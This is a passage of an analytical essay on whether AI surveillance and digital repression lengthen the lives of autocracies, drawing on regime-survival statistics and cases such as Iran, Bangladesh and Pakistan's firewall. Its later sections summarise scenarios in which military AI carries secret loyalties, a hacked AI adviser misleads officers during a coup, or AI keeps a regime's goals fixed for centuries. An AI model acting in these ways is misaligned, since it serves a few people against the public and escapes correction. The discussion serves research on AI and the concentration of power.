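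The decline in coups accounts for the whole increase in how long autocracies last. Coups had already become less common before social media existed. Digital repression mainly targets protest, which was as dangerous to autocracies after 2000 as before. Digital tools may still have helped rulers. Phones and social media made protests easier to organise, so the risk of an uprising might have risen if governments had not learned to censor and monitor them.

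### Comparing regimes with each other

To test the link more directly, Frantz and colleagues built an index from the judgements of country experts. The experts rated how much each government censored and monitored social media, filtered websites, shut down social media or the whole internet, and got people to use platforms it controlled. The six ratings correlate strongly with one another but only weakly, at about 0.2, with independent counts of internet shutdowns. Frantz and colleagues think the match with the counts is weak because the counts include many local shutdowns, while experts pay more attention to the capital.

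About 40 percent of the 91 autocracies in the data lost power between 2000 and 2017, and the survivors had much higher average scores than the regimes that fell. By 2017, 15 of the 20 lowest-scoring regimes had fallen, compared with 3 of the 20 highest-scoring ones.

Much of that contrast is due to timing. Six of the 15 low-scoring regimes that fell, including those of Mexico, Peru and Taiwan, ended in 2000, before Facebook or YouTube existed. They had low scores partly because there was little online activity to repress. A regime that survived until 2017 had many more years to acquire tools for digital repression.

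Frantz and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that adjusts for the year, the regime's age, national income, how much citizens do online, the government's technical capacity, and whether a senior officer or an established party leads the regime. In this model, a regime that scored one unit higher on the index (slightly more than one standard deviation) had a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower. That difference is about a third of the average risk, which was 3.7 percent. At a yearly risk of 2.4 percent, a regime would last about 42 years on average, compared with 27 years at 3.7 percent.

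There are good reasons to doubt that digital repression caused a difference that large. Uprisings accounted for only about 0.9 points of the yearly risk in this period, so preventing all of them would not have lowered the total by 1.3 points. Digital repression would also have had to protect regimes from elections, coups or wars. The estimate was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two other standard methods.

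The model also leaves out how regimes came to power. China, Iran and Cuba rank among the 20 most digitally repressive autocracies, and all three regimes began with a revolution. As Levitsky and Way argue, such regimes tend to have loyal armies and few organised rivals. These three might have lasted just as long with an uncensored internet.

### Comparing a regime with itself

Comparing the same regime in different years avoids this problem, because a regime's origins do not change. When Frantz and colleagues did this, they found that the effect of digital repression on the risk of collapse was close to zero and statistically insignificant.

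This result weakens the case for an effect more than the first result supports it, but it does not rule one out. The data include only 41 collapses, and many regimes' scores barely changed in 17 years. A real effect could also be hidden if rulers tighten control when they feel threatened, as Chinese police do by buying facial recognition.

The same kind of comparison did show an effect on protest. In an average year, an autocracy had a 58 percent chance of at least one anti-government protest of 50 people or more. A one-unit rise in digital repression reduced that chance by 4 to 6 percentage points the following year.

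Frantz and colleagues illustrate this finding with Cambodia, where thousands of people protested against a fraudulent election in 2013. Protests peaked at 36 in 2014 and fell to one by 2017, while the government blocked Facebook for a time, set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet and passed a law giving itself more power over telecommunications companies. But the movement had begun to fade by July 2014, before the team started work late that year and the law passed in late 2015, so neither can explain why the protests first declined. The government had also used a great deal of force against the protesters.

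According to the same study, autocracies that increased digital repression also increased torture and political killings. Frantz and colleagues suggest that security forces use online monitoring to identify whom to arrest. If they are right, some of the fall in protest that seems to come from digital tools is due to the violence those tools make easier.

### A small rise in a broad index

Digital repression has kept spreading. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), an essay by Joshi and Steven Feldstein for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, reports that the average country's digital repression score rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. The number of countries above the mean rose from 86 to 91. China, Russia and Myanmar became more repressive, but so did the United States, Argentina and Italy, which started from low levels.

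These scores cover democracies as well as autocracies, and they do not measure AI directly. The Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data), which Feldstein maintains, combines eight expert ratings. Five also appear in the index that Frantz and colleagues used: website filtering, internet shutdowns, social media shutdowns, censorship and monitoring. The other three cover false information spread by governments, false information spread by parties, and arrests for online posts. None covers street cameras or facial recognition.

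The index would therefore miss much of what AI changes. A government's score would stay the same if it replaced a thousand human censors with a language model that deleted the same posts, but would rise if it switched off the internet more often, even without using any AI. Researchers usually scale such indexes so that one unit is about one standard deviation, which would make a rise of 0.04 very small. Joshi names AI as a big factor behind the rise, which is plausible, but the scores cannot confirm it.

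Carrozza and colleagues point out that the China Dissent Monitor, a project that tracks protests, has recorded a growing number of them even as digital surveillance has expanded. People in China still protest often, mostly about wages, land and local corruption, despite being among the most heavily monitored in the world. The rise in recorded protests does not prove that surveillance fails, since there might have been even more protests without it.

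### Iran, Bangladesh, Nepal and Hungary

Four recent political crises show how digital control worked when a government was in real danger:

| Country | Digital tools | Threat | How the leader lost power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2026 | Street cameras, total communications shutdown | Nationwide uprising | Foreign air strike, weeks after the uprising | Regime survived |
| Bangladesh, 2024 | Online monitoring, internet shutdown | Student-led uprising | Popular uprising | Regime fell |
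| Nepal, 2025 | Ban on 26 social media platforms | Youth protests | Resignation under pressure from protests | Government fell |
| Hungary, 2026 | Spyware, facial recognition, control of much of the media | Opposition campaign | Election | Government fell |

After protests in 2022 against its compulsory headscarf, Iran installed AI-equipped street cameras to detect women who were not wearing one. Many women still defied the rule. On 28 December 2025, protests began over an economic crisis and spread to all 31 provinces. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* points out that the cameras did not prevent millions of people from joining the largest protests since 1979. This is a limited test of the technology, because the government bought the cameras to enforce a dress code, and cameras that help the police fine individual women would be of little use against crowds of that size.

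Shutting down communications, a much simpler tool, may have helped the regime more. The UN Human Rights Council's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026) describe how the government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines on the evening of 8 January. People could not find out what was happening in other cities or reach their relatives, and the killing escalated soon after the shutdown. On 9 January, according to the findings, Iran's National Security Council reportedly ordered the security forces to crack down "without any restraint". Witnesses saw them fire on crowds with rifles and heavy machine guns.

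Estimates of the death toll vary widely. On 21 January, an Iranian state foundation put it at 3,117, including members of the security forces. By late February, HRANA, a human rights group, had estimated more than 7,000 deaths, up to 6,500 of them protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the toll may have exceeded 30,000, but do not explain the figure. HRANA's estimate is the safest guide, though it may well be too low, because the shutdown and threats against bereaved families made deaths hard to document. In September, UN investigators concluded that security forces had killed people "on a massive scale in all provinces", according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). By then, Iran had executed at least 29 men in connection with the protests.

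The regime then survived the killing of its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the bombing campaign that the United States and Israel began on 28 February. His son Mojtaba succeeded him. In August, Perry (2026) reported in *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession* that Israeli officials believed the new leader was badly wounded, and that he had not appeared in public. Former intelligence officials told her that the Revolutionary Guards, the military force founded to protect the Islamic Republic, might now dominate important decisions. At the end of October, the UN's special rapporteur was still describing executions, mass arrests and internet blackouts, according to Aslani (2026) in *UN Rapporteur Exposes Iran Regime’s Escalating Repression, Executions, and Internet Blackouts*. If the Guards have in fact replaced the clerics, researchers may later decide that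 the regime did change.

Bangladesh is the most useful comparison with Iran. Of the roughly 90 regimes ranked by Frantz and colleagues, Iran's was the 12th most digitally repressive and Bangladesh's the 14th. Both governments faced a mass uprising, cut off the internet and killed hundreds of people or more. But in August 2024 the Bangladeshi army refused to keep shooting at crowds to enforce a curfew, and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled to India. Iran's security forces kept firing. The two governments had similar scores for digital control, so the loyalty of their forces better explains the different outcomes. Iran's Guards owe their existence to the revolution, while the Bangladeshi army could expect to survive the fall of Hasina's government.

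Nepal's protests in September 2025 show that a social media ban can provoke people, but they are not an example of an autocracy falling, because Nepal was a democracy. Frantz and colleagues count it as an autocracy only from 2002 to 2006. The government banned 26 platforms when many young people were already angry about nepotism and corruption. They took to the streets, the police killed 19 people on the first day, and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned on the second.

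Hungary is also a borderline case, because V-Dem classed it as an electoral autocracy but Frantz and colleagues did not count it as an autocracy. Viktor Orbán's government, in power since 2010, had bought the spyware Pegasus, which investigators found on journalists' phones. In 2025 it let the police use facial recognition to identify people at a banned Pride march, which still drew a record crowd. Voters removed Orbán in 2026. Joshi partly credits people who exposed corruption and reached voters through channels the state did not control.

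Carrozza and colleagues argue that AI helps governments that are becoming autocratic more than it helps established autocracies, because the former can now buy surveillance that would once have taken decades to build. Orbán's defeat shows that this help has limits when votes are counted honestly and the government can't choose its opponents.

### Why famous cases mislead

These cases attract attention because a government fell or nearly fell. Choosing cases by how they ended, which researchers call selecting on the outcome, can make a useful tool look ineffective.

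Suppose that 50 autocracies have strong digital control and 50 do not, and that over ten years uprisings topple 5 of the first group and 10 of the second. In this example, digital control has halved the risk. But someone who studied only the 15 successful uprisings would see that five toppled heavily monitored regimes, and might conclude that monitoring does not work. Someone who studied only China and Saudi Arabia would give monitoring too much credit, because both regimes were stable long before they had facial recognition.

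It is safer to pick regimes by their level of digital control and then see what happened to them. Of the 20 highest-scoring autocracies in the ranking by Frantz and colleagues, Tunisia's fell to protests in 2011, despite having the third-highest score. Egypt's fell soon afterwards, and Iraq's had fallen to a foreign invasion in 2003. At least three more have fallen since the data ended, Sudan's in 2019 and Bangladesh's and Syria's in 2024. Six out of 20 in roughly 25 years is still a fairly low rate. But going by how each regime formally ended, two fell to protest movements and one each to an election, an invasion, a coup and a rebel offensive, so high digital control has not ruled out any of the main ways that autocracies fall.

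### How many years could AI add?

Suppose a regime has a 5 percent chance of falling each year. Popular uprisings account for one percentage point of that risk and insiders for two. If AI halved the risk of an uprising, the total would fall to 4.5 percent and the regime's expected life would rise from 20 years to about 22.

These proportions are close to the real ones for 1946 to 2010, which give the same results to the nearest year. The newer figures for 2001 to 2017 give a different picture, because uprisings caused 23 percent of collapses and coups only 9 percent:

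| What AI does | Expected life, 5% yearly risk | Expected life, 2001–2017 figures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 years | 26 years |
| Halves the risk from uprisings | 22 years | 30 years |
| Halves the risks from uprisings and insiders | 29 years | 31 years |
| Removes both risks | 50 years | 39 years |

Protection against insiders matters most in the first column but adds little in the second, because coups had become so rare. The second column may understate the danger from insiders, since it leaves out rule changes within the ruling group and the West African coups since 2020. The first column is more relevant to a ruler in Mali or Niger.

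No study comes close to showing that AI can halve either risk. A more realistic starting point is the estimate by Frantz and colleagues that a one-unit rise in digital repression cut the chance of protest from 58 percent to about 53 percent, a relative fall of roughly 9 percent. If digital repression cut the risk of a successful uprising by the same proportion, the regime would be expected to last about six months longer.

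The calculation also treats the routes as independent, but each can affect the others. Frantz and colleagues note that many of the elections that ended autocracies were held during or after mass protests, such as Egypt's in 2012. Preventing protests could also prevent some election defeats. If half of the election defeats between 2001 and 2017 depended on protests, halving the risk of uprisings would raise expected life to about 32 years instead of 30.

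Blocking protest can also make other threats worse, because people who can no longer demonstrate may join an armed rebellion or support officers who promise to remove the ruler. In the first column, if the risk from insiders rose from 2 points to 2.5, it would cancel the gain from halving the risk of an uprising.

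## What does this evidence say about AI and the concentration of power?

Power becomes more concentrated when effective control shifts to fewer people. The evidence from autocracies supports a modest version of the fear that AI will cause this. By helping police and officials, AI can make some existing regimes slightly harder to remove. The more alarming versions depend on AI replacing police, soldiers and officials, and no government has yet replaced enough of them for anyone to measure the result.

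### Four scenarios

In the mildest scenario, an existing autocracy becomes harder to remove. The same rulers, police and officials stay in place and use AI as a better tool. This scenario requires only that their use of AI lowers the regime's total risk of falling.

A second possibility is that a small group seizes power. Davidson and colleagues argue that a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could do this, even in an established democracy. They assume that AI surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, planning and hacking. They also assume that at least one of three things goes wrong: an institution deploys AI workers that obey only its leader, someone builds secret loyalties into AI systems, or a few people keep the most powerful systems to themselves.

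The third scenario could happen without anyone planning it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how companies and governments could replace people with AI because it works better or because their rivals have already done so. They assume that AI becomes better than people at almost all work, that institutions serve people largely because they need them, and that voting and regulation cannot make up for the loss of that need.

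In the last scenario, a regime becomes permanent. Writing for Econlib (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the work people do, would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue fixed goals for millions of years. The institution would need AI that keeps those goals unchanged and enough power to defeat any rival.

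These scenarios can work against each other. An engineer who controls the army's robots is as much a threat to a dictator as to a president, so technology that makes coups easier could end existing autocracies sooner.

### How many people a ruler needs

The three larger scenarios rest on the premise that rulers are restrained because they need many people to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues write that "even dictators rely on others to maintain their power", and Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces.

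Research on autocracies supports this much, but the people who bring a ruler down are usually few, since insiders have removed far more dictators than popular uprisings have. Caplan (2007), in *Mises’ democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, criticises the economist Ludwig von Mises for claiming that dictators must follow public opinion or be overthrown, and argues that Mises seriously overestimated how well the threat of revolution restrains them.

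The premise is weaker still when it implies that rulers treat people well because they need them. A ruler who needs workers can pay them, but he can also force them to work, as Stalin did in the Soviet labour camps.

It therefore matters which people AI replaces. If a ruler no longer needed armed insiders, he would escape the people who have most often removed dictators. No longer needing ordinary workers and taxpayers might do little to prolong his rule, though their lives could get much worse.

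### Helping enforcers and replacing them

Almost all the evidence concerns AI that helps people carry out a ruler's orders. Moscow's cameras, for example, led to arrests only because officers went to protesters' homes. Even on generous assumptions, the measured effects of surveillance on protest would add only a year or two to a typical regime's life.

The same evidence cannot confirm or refute claims about AI that replaces enforcers. A study of police who use cameras is little guide to robots that could clear a square without police. The small effects so far do not show that the larger scenarios are unlikely, nor does the spread of cameras show that those scenarios have begun.

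An Israeli military system shows how AI meant to help people make decisions can end up replacing their judgment. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six government AI systems, including Lavender, which Israel used in Gaza to recommend people as military targets. The army said analysts checked whether each target met its legal criteria. According to investigative reports cited in the paper, analysts spent about 20 seconds on each one, mainly to confirm that the target was male, although the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time.

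The analysts still had the authority to reject a target, but they exercised little judgement. Counting the people in a security force would not reveal this change. Commanders using Lavender still needed soldiers to carry out the strikes, and those soldiers could have refused.

### Coups with fewer plotters

Davidson and colleagues count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and note that a few battalions were sometimes enough if the rest of the army stayed out. They describe four ways military AI could make even those battalions unnecessary. A leader could have the army's robots built to obey him personally, a developer could give them a secret loyalty, a hacker could take control of them, or someone with far better AI than everyone else could build a private force before anyone noticed.

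A smaller conspiracy is also harder to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each plotter has the same independent chance of giving the plot away:

| Number of plotters | Plot stays secret if each has a 5% chance of exposing it | Plot stays secret if each has a 15% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 4% |
| 2 | 90% | 72% |

If AI surveillance explains the higher figure, it almost rules out a plot that needs twenty officers, but a plot by two engineers still has a good chance of staying secret. A ruler who watches his generals closely and automates his army may therefore be protected against a coup by his officers but newly vulnerable to one by a few engineers.

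AI may help a coup succeed even without robot soldiers. Coups often succeed because officers believe that the plotters have already won. In a hypothetical scenario from Davidson and colleagues, plotters hack the AI adviser that most of an army uses and have it tell everyone that the coup has broad support. This would work only if officers trusted the same system and had no quick way to check with one another.

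There are also good reasons for doubt. Before a leader can use an automated army, legislators have to fund it, generals have to accept it and companies have to build it. Many of these people would have reason to object to a system that obeyed one person. Davidson and colleagues reply that a war or the fear of falling behind a rival could rush them into accepting it, and that unclear rules might then leave it open to one person's control. For example, robots might be instructed to obey both the law and the president, but not told what to do when the two conflict.

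Exclusive access also requires a long lead over competitors. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues noted that only three companies had ever held the top score on a difficult test of scientific knowledge. They expected rising costs and government control to reduce the number of leading developers. If several companies stay close in capability, each can check the others' systems for hidden loyalties, and a government can buy from more than one.

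*Here Are The Pathways* describes the threat as convincing but acknowledges that it is newly formulated and has had little empirical study. The history of coups shows that a few armed people can take over a state when nobody stops them, but it provides no way to estimate how likely this becomes when weapons can operate themselves.

Davidson and colleagues propose precautions that are easiest to adopt before anyone needs them. Large groups of military robots could require approval from several officers, the robots could come from different companies, and independent auditors could check them for hidden loyalties. These proposals are meant for democracies. An autocrat would probably welcome the audits, which protect him from his suppliers, but he would reject any rule that let his robots disobey him.

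### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people influence institutions. People do so openly when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence because institutions cannot work without them. A government that needs healthy soldiers and educated taxpayers has some reason to run hospitals and schools, whether or not it holds elections.

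AI could weaken that second kind of influence in several ways at once. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages (the "intelligence curse"), and machines could replace police who might refuse an order. AI could also draft and interpret laws so complicated that citizens could not challenge them without AI of their own. Kulveit and colleagues argue that each change makes the others harder to resist. For example, a company that saves money by replacing workers can spend some of it lobbying against laws that would protect workers.

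People might lose power even while they are richer than ever. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people live well but decide less and less, and absolute disempowerment when they can no longer secure even basic necessities. The lost power might not pass to other people at all, because the owners and ministers nominally in charge could also come to depend on systems they do not understand. That would not be a concentration of power in the usual sense.

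Votes can protect people whom the economy does not need. Most retired people no longer work or serve in the army, but they vote, so democratic governments spend heavily on their pensions and health care. However, pensioners also have the support of working children and of neighbours who expect to retire, and it is uncertain whether votes would still be enough if almost nobody worked.

Autocracies are a harder test because their citizens cannot vote rulers out. Some oil-rich rulers, such as Oman's, have still shared wealth with people whose taxes they hardly needed. But they did so partly because they feared revolt, and better surveillance could reduce that fear.

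*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises this family of scenarios for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. An interruption would give voters and governments time to respond. Kulveit and colleagues would probably answer that noticing the problem is not enough, because any country or company that held back would fall behind those that did not.

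An early sign would be a lasting fall in the share of income that goes to workers. Kulveit and colleagues say labour's share of American GDP has been around 60 percent for over a century. A fall would show that the economy depended less on human labour, but it would support the whole argument only if it also affected how governments treat people.

### Could a regime last for a thousand years?

The most notorious totalitarian regimes were fairly short-lived. As Caplan wrote for Econlib (2005), Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Communist Party fell in 1991. He asked whether totalitarian rule is inherently short-lived or whether these regimes ended early by luck. If it was luck, later rulers could learn from these regimes' mistakes.

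A regime that lasts a thousand years needs an extremely low yearly risk of falling:

| Regime | Yearly risk | Expected life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average autocracy | 5% | 20 years | Practically none |
| Average monarchy | 2% | 50 years | About 1 in 600 million |
| Average autocracy threatened only by foreign powers | 0.2% | 500 years | 14% |
| Regime with an even chance of lasting 1,000 years | 0.07% | About 1,400 years | 50% |

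The table assumes that the risk stays constant, which is unlikely over such a long time, but it still shows that the regimes on record are far from permanent. AI that halved the risk of both coups and uprisings would make little difference to the last column. A permanent regime would have to eliminate nearly every way of losing power. *Stable totalitarianism* lists the usual ways as war, resistance and failed succession.

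Caplan considers succession the most important. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives. A contributor quoted in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6* suggests that this happens because the first dictator eliminates everyone as ruthless as he is, leaving only milder people to succeed him. North Korea may be an exception because its rulers could train their own sons.

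But these successions changed what the regimes did without ending them. The Soviet regime outlived Stalin by 38 years, and China's Communist Party was still in power fifty years after Mao's death. Succession is a stronger limit on permanent totalitarianism than on permanent autocracy, because a party can give up its founder's aims and still survive for a long time. Caplan argues in his chapter *The totalitarian threat* that only a small fraction of totalitarian brutality was necessary to keep power, so such a party can also survive with much less violence.

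Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that an AI system would not have to die or retire. It could store a precise record of its founders' goals, keep many copies and correct any errors in them. Later systems could check their decisions against the original record, so the regime would never need a human successor.

A similar argument applies to splits within the elite. AI officials could all share the same goals, unlike human officials, who have careers and families of their own. This holds only if developers can give AI exactly the goals they intend. The founders would also have to agree on those goals, and generals and ministers who know they are choosing the rules for the last time have more to fight over than in an ordinary struggle for power.

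War is harder to dismiss. The regime in the third row of the table has abolished every domestic danger, but foreign powers would still probably end it within a thousand years. According to Caplan, competition with freer countries also forces totalitarian rulers either to fall behind or to expose future leaders to foreign ideas, which may weaken those leaders' commitment. He regards movement towards world government as the greatest political danger because a world government would have no foreign rivals.

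The lock-in argument also requires a country, or an alliance of countries, that nobody else can defeat. Davidson and colleagues suggest that rapid AI progress might give one country a large enough lead. Without such a lead, a regime whose machines pursued the same goals forever would still have to compete with countries that could change theirs.

Economic shocks are a weaker limit on autocratic rule. Even today, slumps only modestly raise an autocracy's risk of falling, and robots would not desert over unpaid wages. The robots would still need electricity and spare parts, but a regime planning centuries ahead could store these or learn to produce them.

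All these replies concern what might become possible, not what is likely. The writer Holden Karnofsky's wider argument about the importance of this century relies partly on lock-in, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he names lock-in as one of the weakest points and calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Research on past autocracies can show that human rulers have never come close to permanent rule, but not whether AI could remove the obstacles that stopped them.

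### A party, a person, a security service or a supplier

Power may shift within a regime that survives, and the dangers depend on who gains it. If AI strengthens a ruling party as an institution, the main danger is a very long autocracy. Party leaders can sometimes replace a ruler who makes disastrous decisions, which helps the party stay in power but also limits the damage the ruler can do.

A single ruler with personal control of surveillance and weapons could ignore the colleagues who might otherwise remove him. Party-led regimes tend to fall sooner under personal rule, so concentrating power this way may make government more dangerous without making it last longer. That pattern could change if machines replaced those colleagues.

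A security service gains power when it controls the files and decides which alerts the ruler sees. It could keep a weak leader in office, choose his successor or take over itself. The regime might still look stable from outside, with the same flag and official ideology.

Suppliers could gain power through the software itself. If one company provided all of an army's AI and could change it remotely, the government would depend on that company's honesty. A supplier can also have too little control over how its system is used. Sania and colleagues found that Flock Safety, an American company that makes licence plate cameras, cannot detect users who abuse its system. Power then passes to thousands of local users, and nobody is clearly responsible for what they do.

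Whether AI concentrates power depends largely on who can change a system's instructions, read its results or switch it off. A government may own a surveillance system's cameras and still have little control over any of these.

### Established democracies

Democracies can decline without AI. Egorov and Sonin (2024) point out that Venezuela had decades of competitive elections before it became an autocracy in this century. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams*, cites data showing 42 countries moving towards autocracy in 2023, before governments had made much use of recent AI. He also cites a study finding that only a fifth of democracies avoided breakdown once decline had begun, so the early steps matter most.

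Von Knebel reviewed research on why elites accepted democracy. Governments that needed mass armies offered soldiers the vote, and many European countries passed universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars. Industrialists needed educated workers, which gave workers more bargaining power. Elites had less to fear from poor voters where incomes were more equal and owners could move their wealth abroad to escape high taxes. Von Knebel argues that AI could reverse much of this by replacing soldiers and workers and by concentrating wealth in data centres and other assets.

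He sees two main paths to autocracy. On one, inequality rises until the rich would rather end democracy than pay for redistribution. On the other, automated weapons free leaders from depending on citizen armies and make revolts easier to suppress.

But democracy may last for different reasons than those that started it. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the men it no longer conscripted. Von Knebel also concentrates on transitions that elites started or supported, whereas Treisman found that most democratisation came from rulers' mistakes. If elites never made the bargain that von Knebel describes, AI cannot remove their reason for keeping it. His argument is more persuasive as an explanation of why future elites might have less to lose by attacking democracy than as a prediction that they will attack it.

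An elected leader who wants to stay in power has to find his opponents, weaken them and get around the courts and officials who object. AI could make some of these steps easier than others. Davidson and colleagues observe that governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use. If software could check every tax return or minor permit, a leader could direct the closest checks at journalists and opposition donors. Many of the violations found would be real, so a judge who looked at a single case might see nothing wrong.

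The tools for finding opponents already exist. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) describes how American federal agencies can legally buy bulk data that links an anonymous social media account to a name and perhaps a home address. After Edward Snowden revealed the National Security Agency's mass surveillance, the agency struggled to show what it had gained. One of its few successes was catching an $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. Ball argues that the agency had more data than it could analyse, and that language models can now do the analysis. He also describes how the government could use these tools to make mass arrests at a protest, but this scenario is hypothetical and isn't evidence that officials have done so.

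Sania and colleagues provide better evidence of current use. They found features that help authoritarian practices, such as weak supervision or combining unrelated databases, in both democracies and autocracies, though they had expected the two to differ greatly. In Britain, 13 police forces use vans with live facial recognition, and officers have wide discretion because no specific law regulates the technology. Flock's cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities. Police have to give a reason when they search its records, but they often write something too vague to check. Informal sharing also lets federal agencies get around state laws on the data.

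Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable abuse and left those that prevent it for later research, but their cases suggest that the systems are much more dangerous in some places than in others. Amsterdam tested a program called SlimmeCheck to detect welfare fraud, and developers found that it wrongly flagged foreigners more often than Dutch citizens. The city scrapped it after a series of bias audits. In Moscow, police used the metro's face-payment system, Sfera, against protesters, and Russian law exempts security agencies from its limits on biometric data.

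A leader with such a system would still need officials and police to cooperate in most of the steps toward ending democracy. But a leader can acquire the surveillance long before those steps, under laws that a previous government passed for other reasons. Flock's network would also be harder to dismantle than Amsterdam's program, because cities, businesses and homeowners' associations all have their own contracts and would have to decide separately to take the cameras down.

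## Where do autocracies get their AI, and does it matter who sells it?

Few autocracies can build advanced AI themselves, so most buy it or download it. A ruler can buy chips for a data centre. He can pay to use a hosted model, which runs on its developer's computers, or download an open-weight model and run it on his own. He can also order a finished product, such as a camera network or a national internet filter, and have the seller install it. How much a seller's refusal hurts him depends on what he would get elsewhere instead, which is called counterfactual availability.

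### The trade in surveillance AI

Finished products are the easiest part of this trade to study because sellers often announce them. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) compiled a database of international deals for surveillance AI, mainly facial recognition. They started from sources that Feldstein had gathered for the Carnegie Endowment, searched companies' websites and news reports, and had people check each deal. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China exported the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

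China exports a lot of technology, so the researchers compared surveillance AI deals with trade in other advanced products, such as robots. After adjusting for the size of the two economies and the distance between them, exporters other than China were about 36 percentage points less likely to have sold a given country surveillance AI than another advanced product, while China was about 12 points more likely. The 36-point shortfall may mean little, because the data on AI deals come mostly from company announcements and the other figures from trade statistics. China's lead over other exporters is more reliable, unless its companies publicise more of their deals. The results were similar when the researchers left out the United States, whose companies might well keep quiet about sales to dictators.

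Part of China's advantage probably comes from its own police, whose contracts made AI firms more likely to export, as *AI-tocracy* found.

The buyers include both democracies and autocracies. Among the 100 largest economies, the average country signed this many deals:

| Seller | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
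| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more surveillance AI, probably because they are richer. But the other group made about a quarter of its deals with China, compared with 9 percent for mature democracies. Chinese aid does not explain this preference, since countries that received more of it were no more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI. The bans that Microsoft, IBM and Google placed on some of their own sales do not explain it either, because the pattern existed before the first ban in 2018.

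Autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher. Beraja and colleagues found no such rise in the years before or after the unrest, in mature democracies, or in purchases of American surveillance AI. Purchases of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, which suggests that rulers were strengthening their means of coercion in general.

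Elections also became less fair in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the technology caused this, since a ruler who is becoming more repressive may both buy cameras and harass the opposition. Election fairness fell about as much where such governments had bought from the United States, although that estimate is less certain. This is some evidence that the buyer's intentions matter more than the seller's nationality.

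The study also bears on how long regimes last. Of the 21 countries that imported the most AI from China during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that imported less. If the imports made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in nine. The comparison also counts only moves to democracy, so it would treat a regime that fell to another dictator as having survived.

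### Pakistan's two firewalls

A Chinese company took over as supplier of Pakistan's national internet filter in 2023, after a Western company left. The Canadian company Sandvine had supplied the first version, which Pakistan installed in 2018, according to Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025). Sandvine ended its contract under pressure from US sanctions, and Geedge Networks, which sells a commercial version of China's Great Firewall, replaced it.

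Geedge built on the hardware Sandvine had left in Pakistan. It improved the system's ability to track traffic and block tools for getting around censorship, as Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) describes. Sandvine's departure therefore seems to have left Pakistan with a better filter. Sandvine might have achieved more by never selling to Pakistan at all. Geedge was founded only in 2018, so Pakistan might have had to wait for a comparable system. But there were other Chinese sellers, and one of them, CEIEC, had already exported firewall technology to Venezuela, according to IETF's *Shadows of control*, a slide presentation to internet engineers.

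Western companies also remained in the supply chain. Amnesty International found that Pakistan's new firewall used components from Niagara Networks in the United States and Thales in France. The New Arab's *Pakistan spying on millions through phone-tapping, firewall, Amnesty says* reports that Niagara told Reuters it follows US export rules and does not know who ends up using its equipment. Thales said it had "nothing to do with the surveillance function" of Geedge's product, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China exports censorship tech to authoritarian regimes* (2025). Both replies may be accurate. A general-purpose part can pass through several companies before it reaches a censor, which makes it hard for the manufacturer to refuse a particular buyer.

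Utimaco, a German company, and Datafusion, an Emirati one, supplied most of a separate system for intercepting calls and messages. A state agent enters a phone number to get access to the phone user's location, calls and texts. Amnesty International says the system can monitor more than four million people at once, or a little under 2 percent of the population.

Geedge has also sold its systems to Myanmar, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. Citing documents leaked from the company in 2025, Benson and Goldstein (2026) report in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* that its researchers explored using language models to combine people's movements, contacts and browsing into profiles of those considered "harmful", and to predict what they would do next. The documents show what the company planned, but Benson and Goldstein say it is unclear what the system can do. Any such system would raise many false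 alarms.

If one seller refuses to supply spyware, which secretly copies data from a phone, the buyer has even more places to look. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) describes a market of 435 connected entities in 42 countries, though not all of them are sellers. China itself once relied on foreign suppliers. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report* (2026), a newsletter from a Chinese human rights group, cites an Associated Press investigation which found that several Silicon Valley companies had helped design and build China's surveillance system with the US government's knowledge.

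### Models to rent and models to keep

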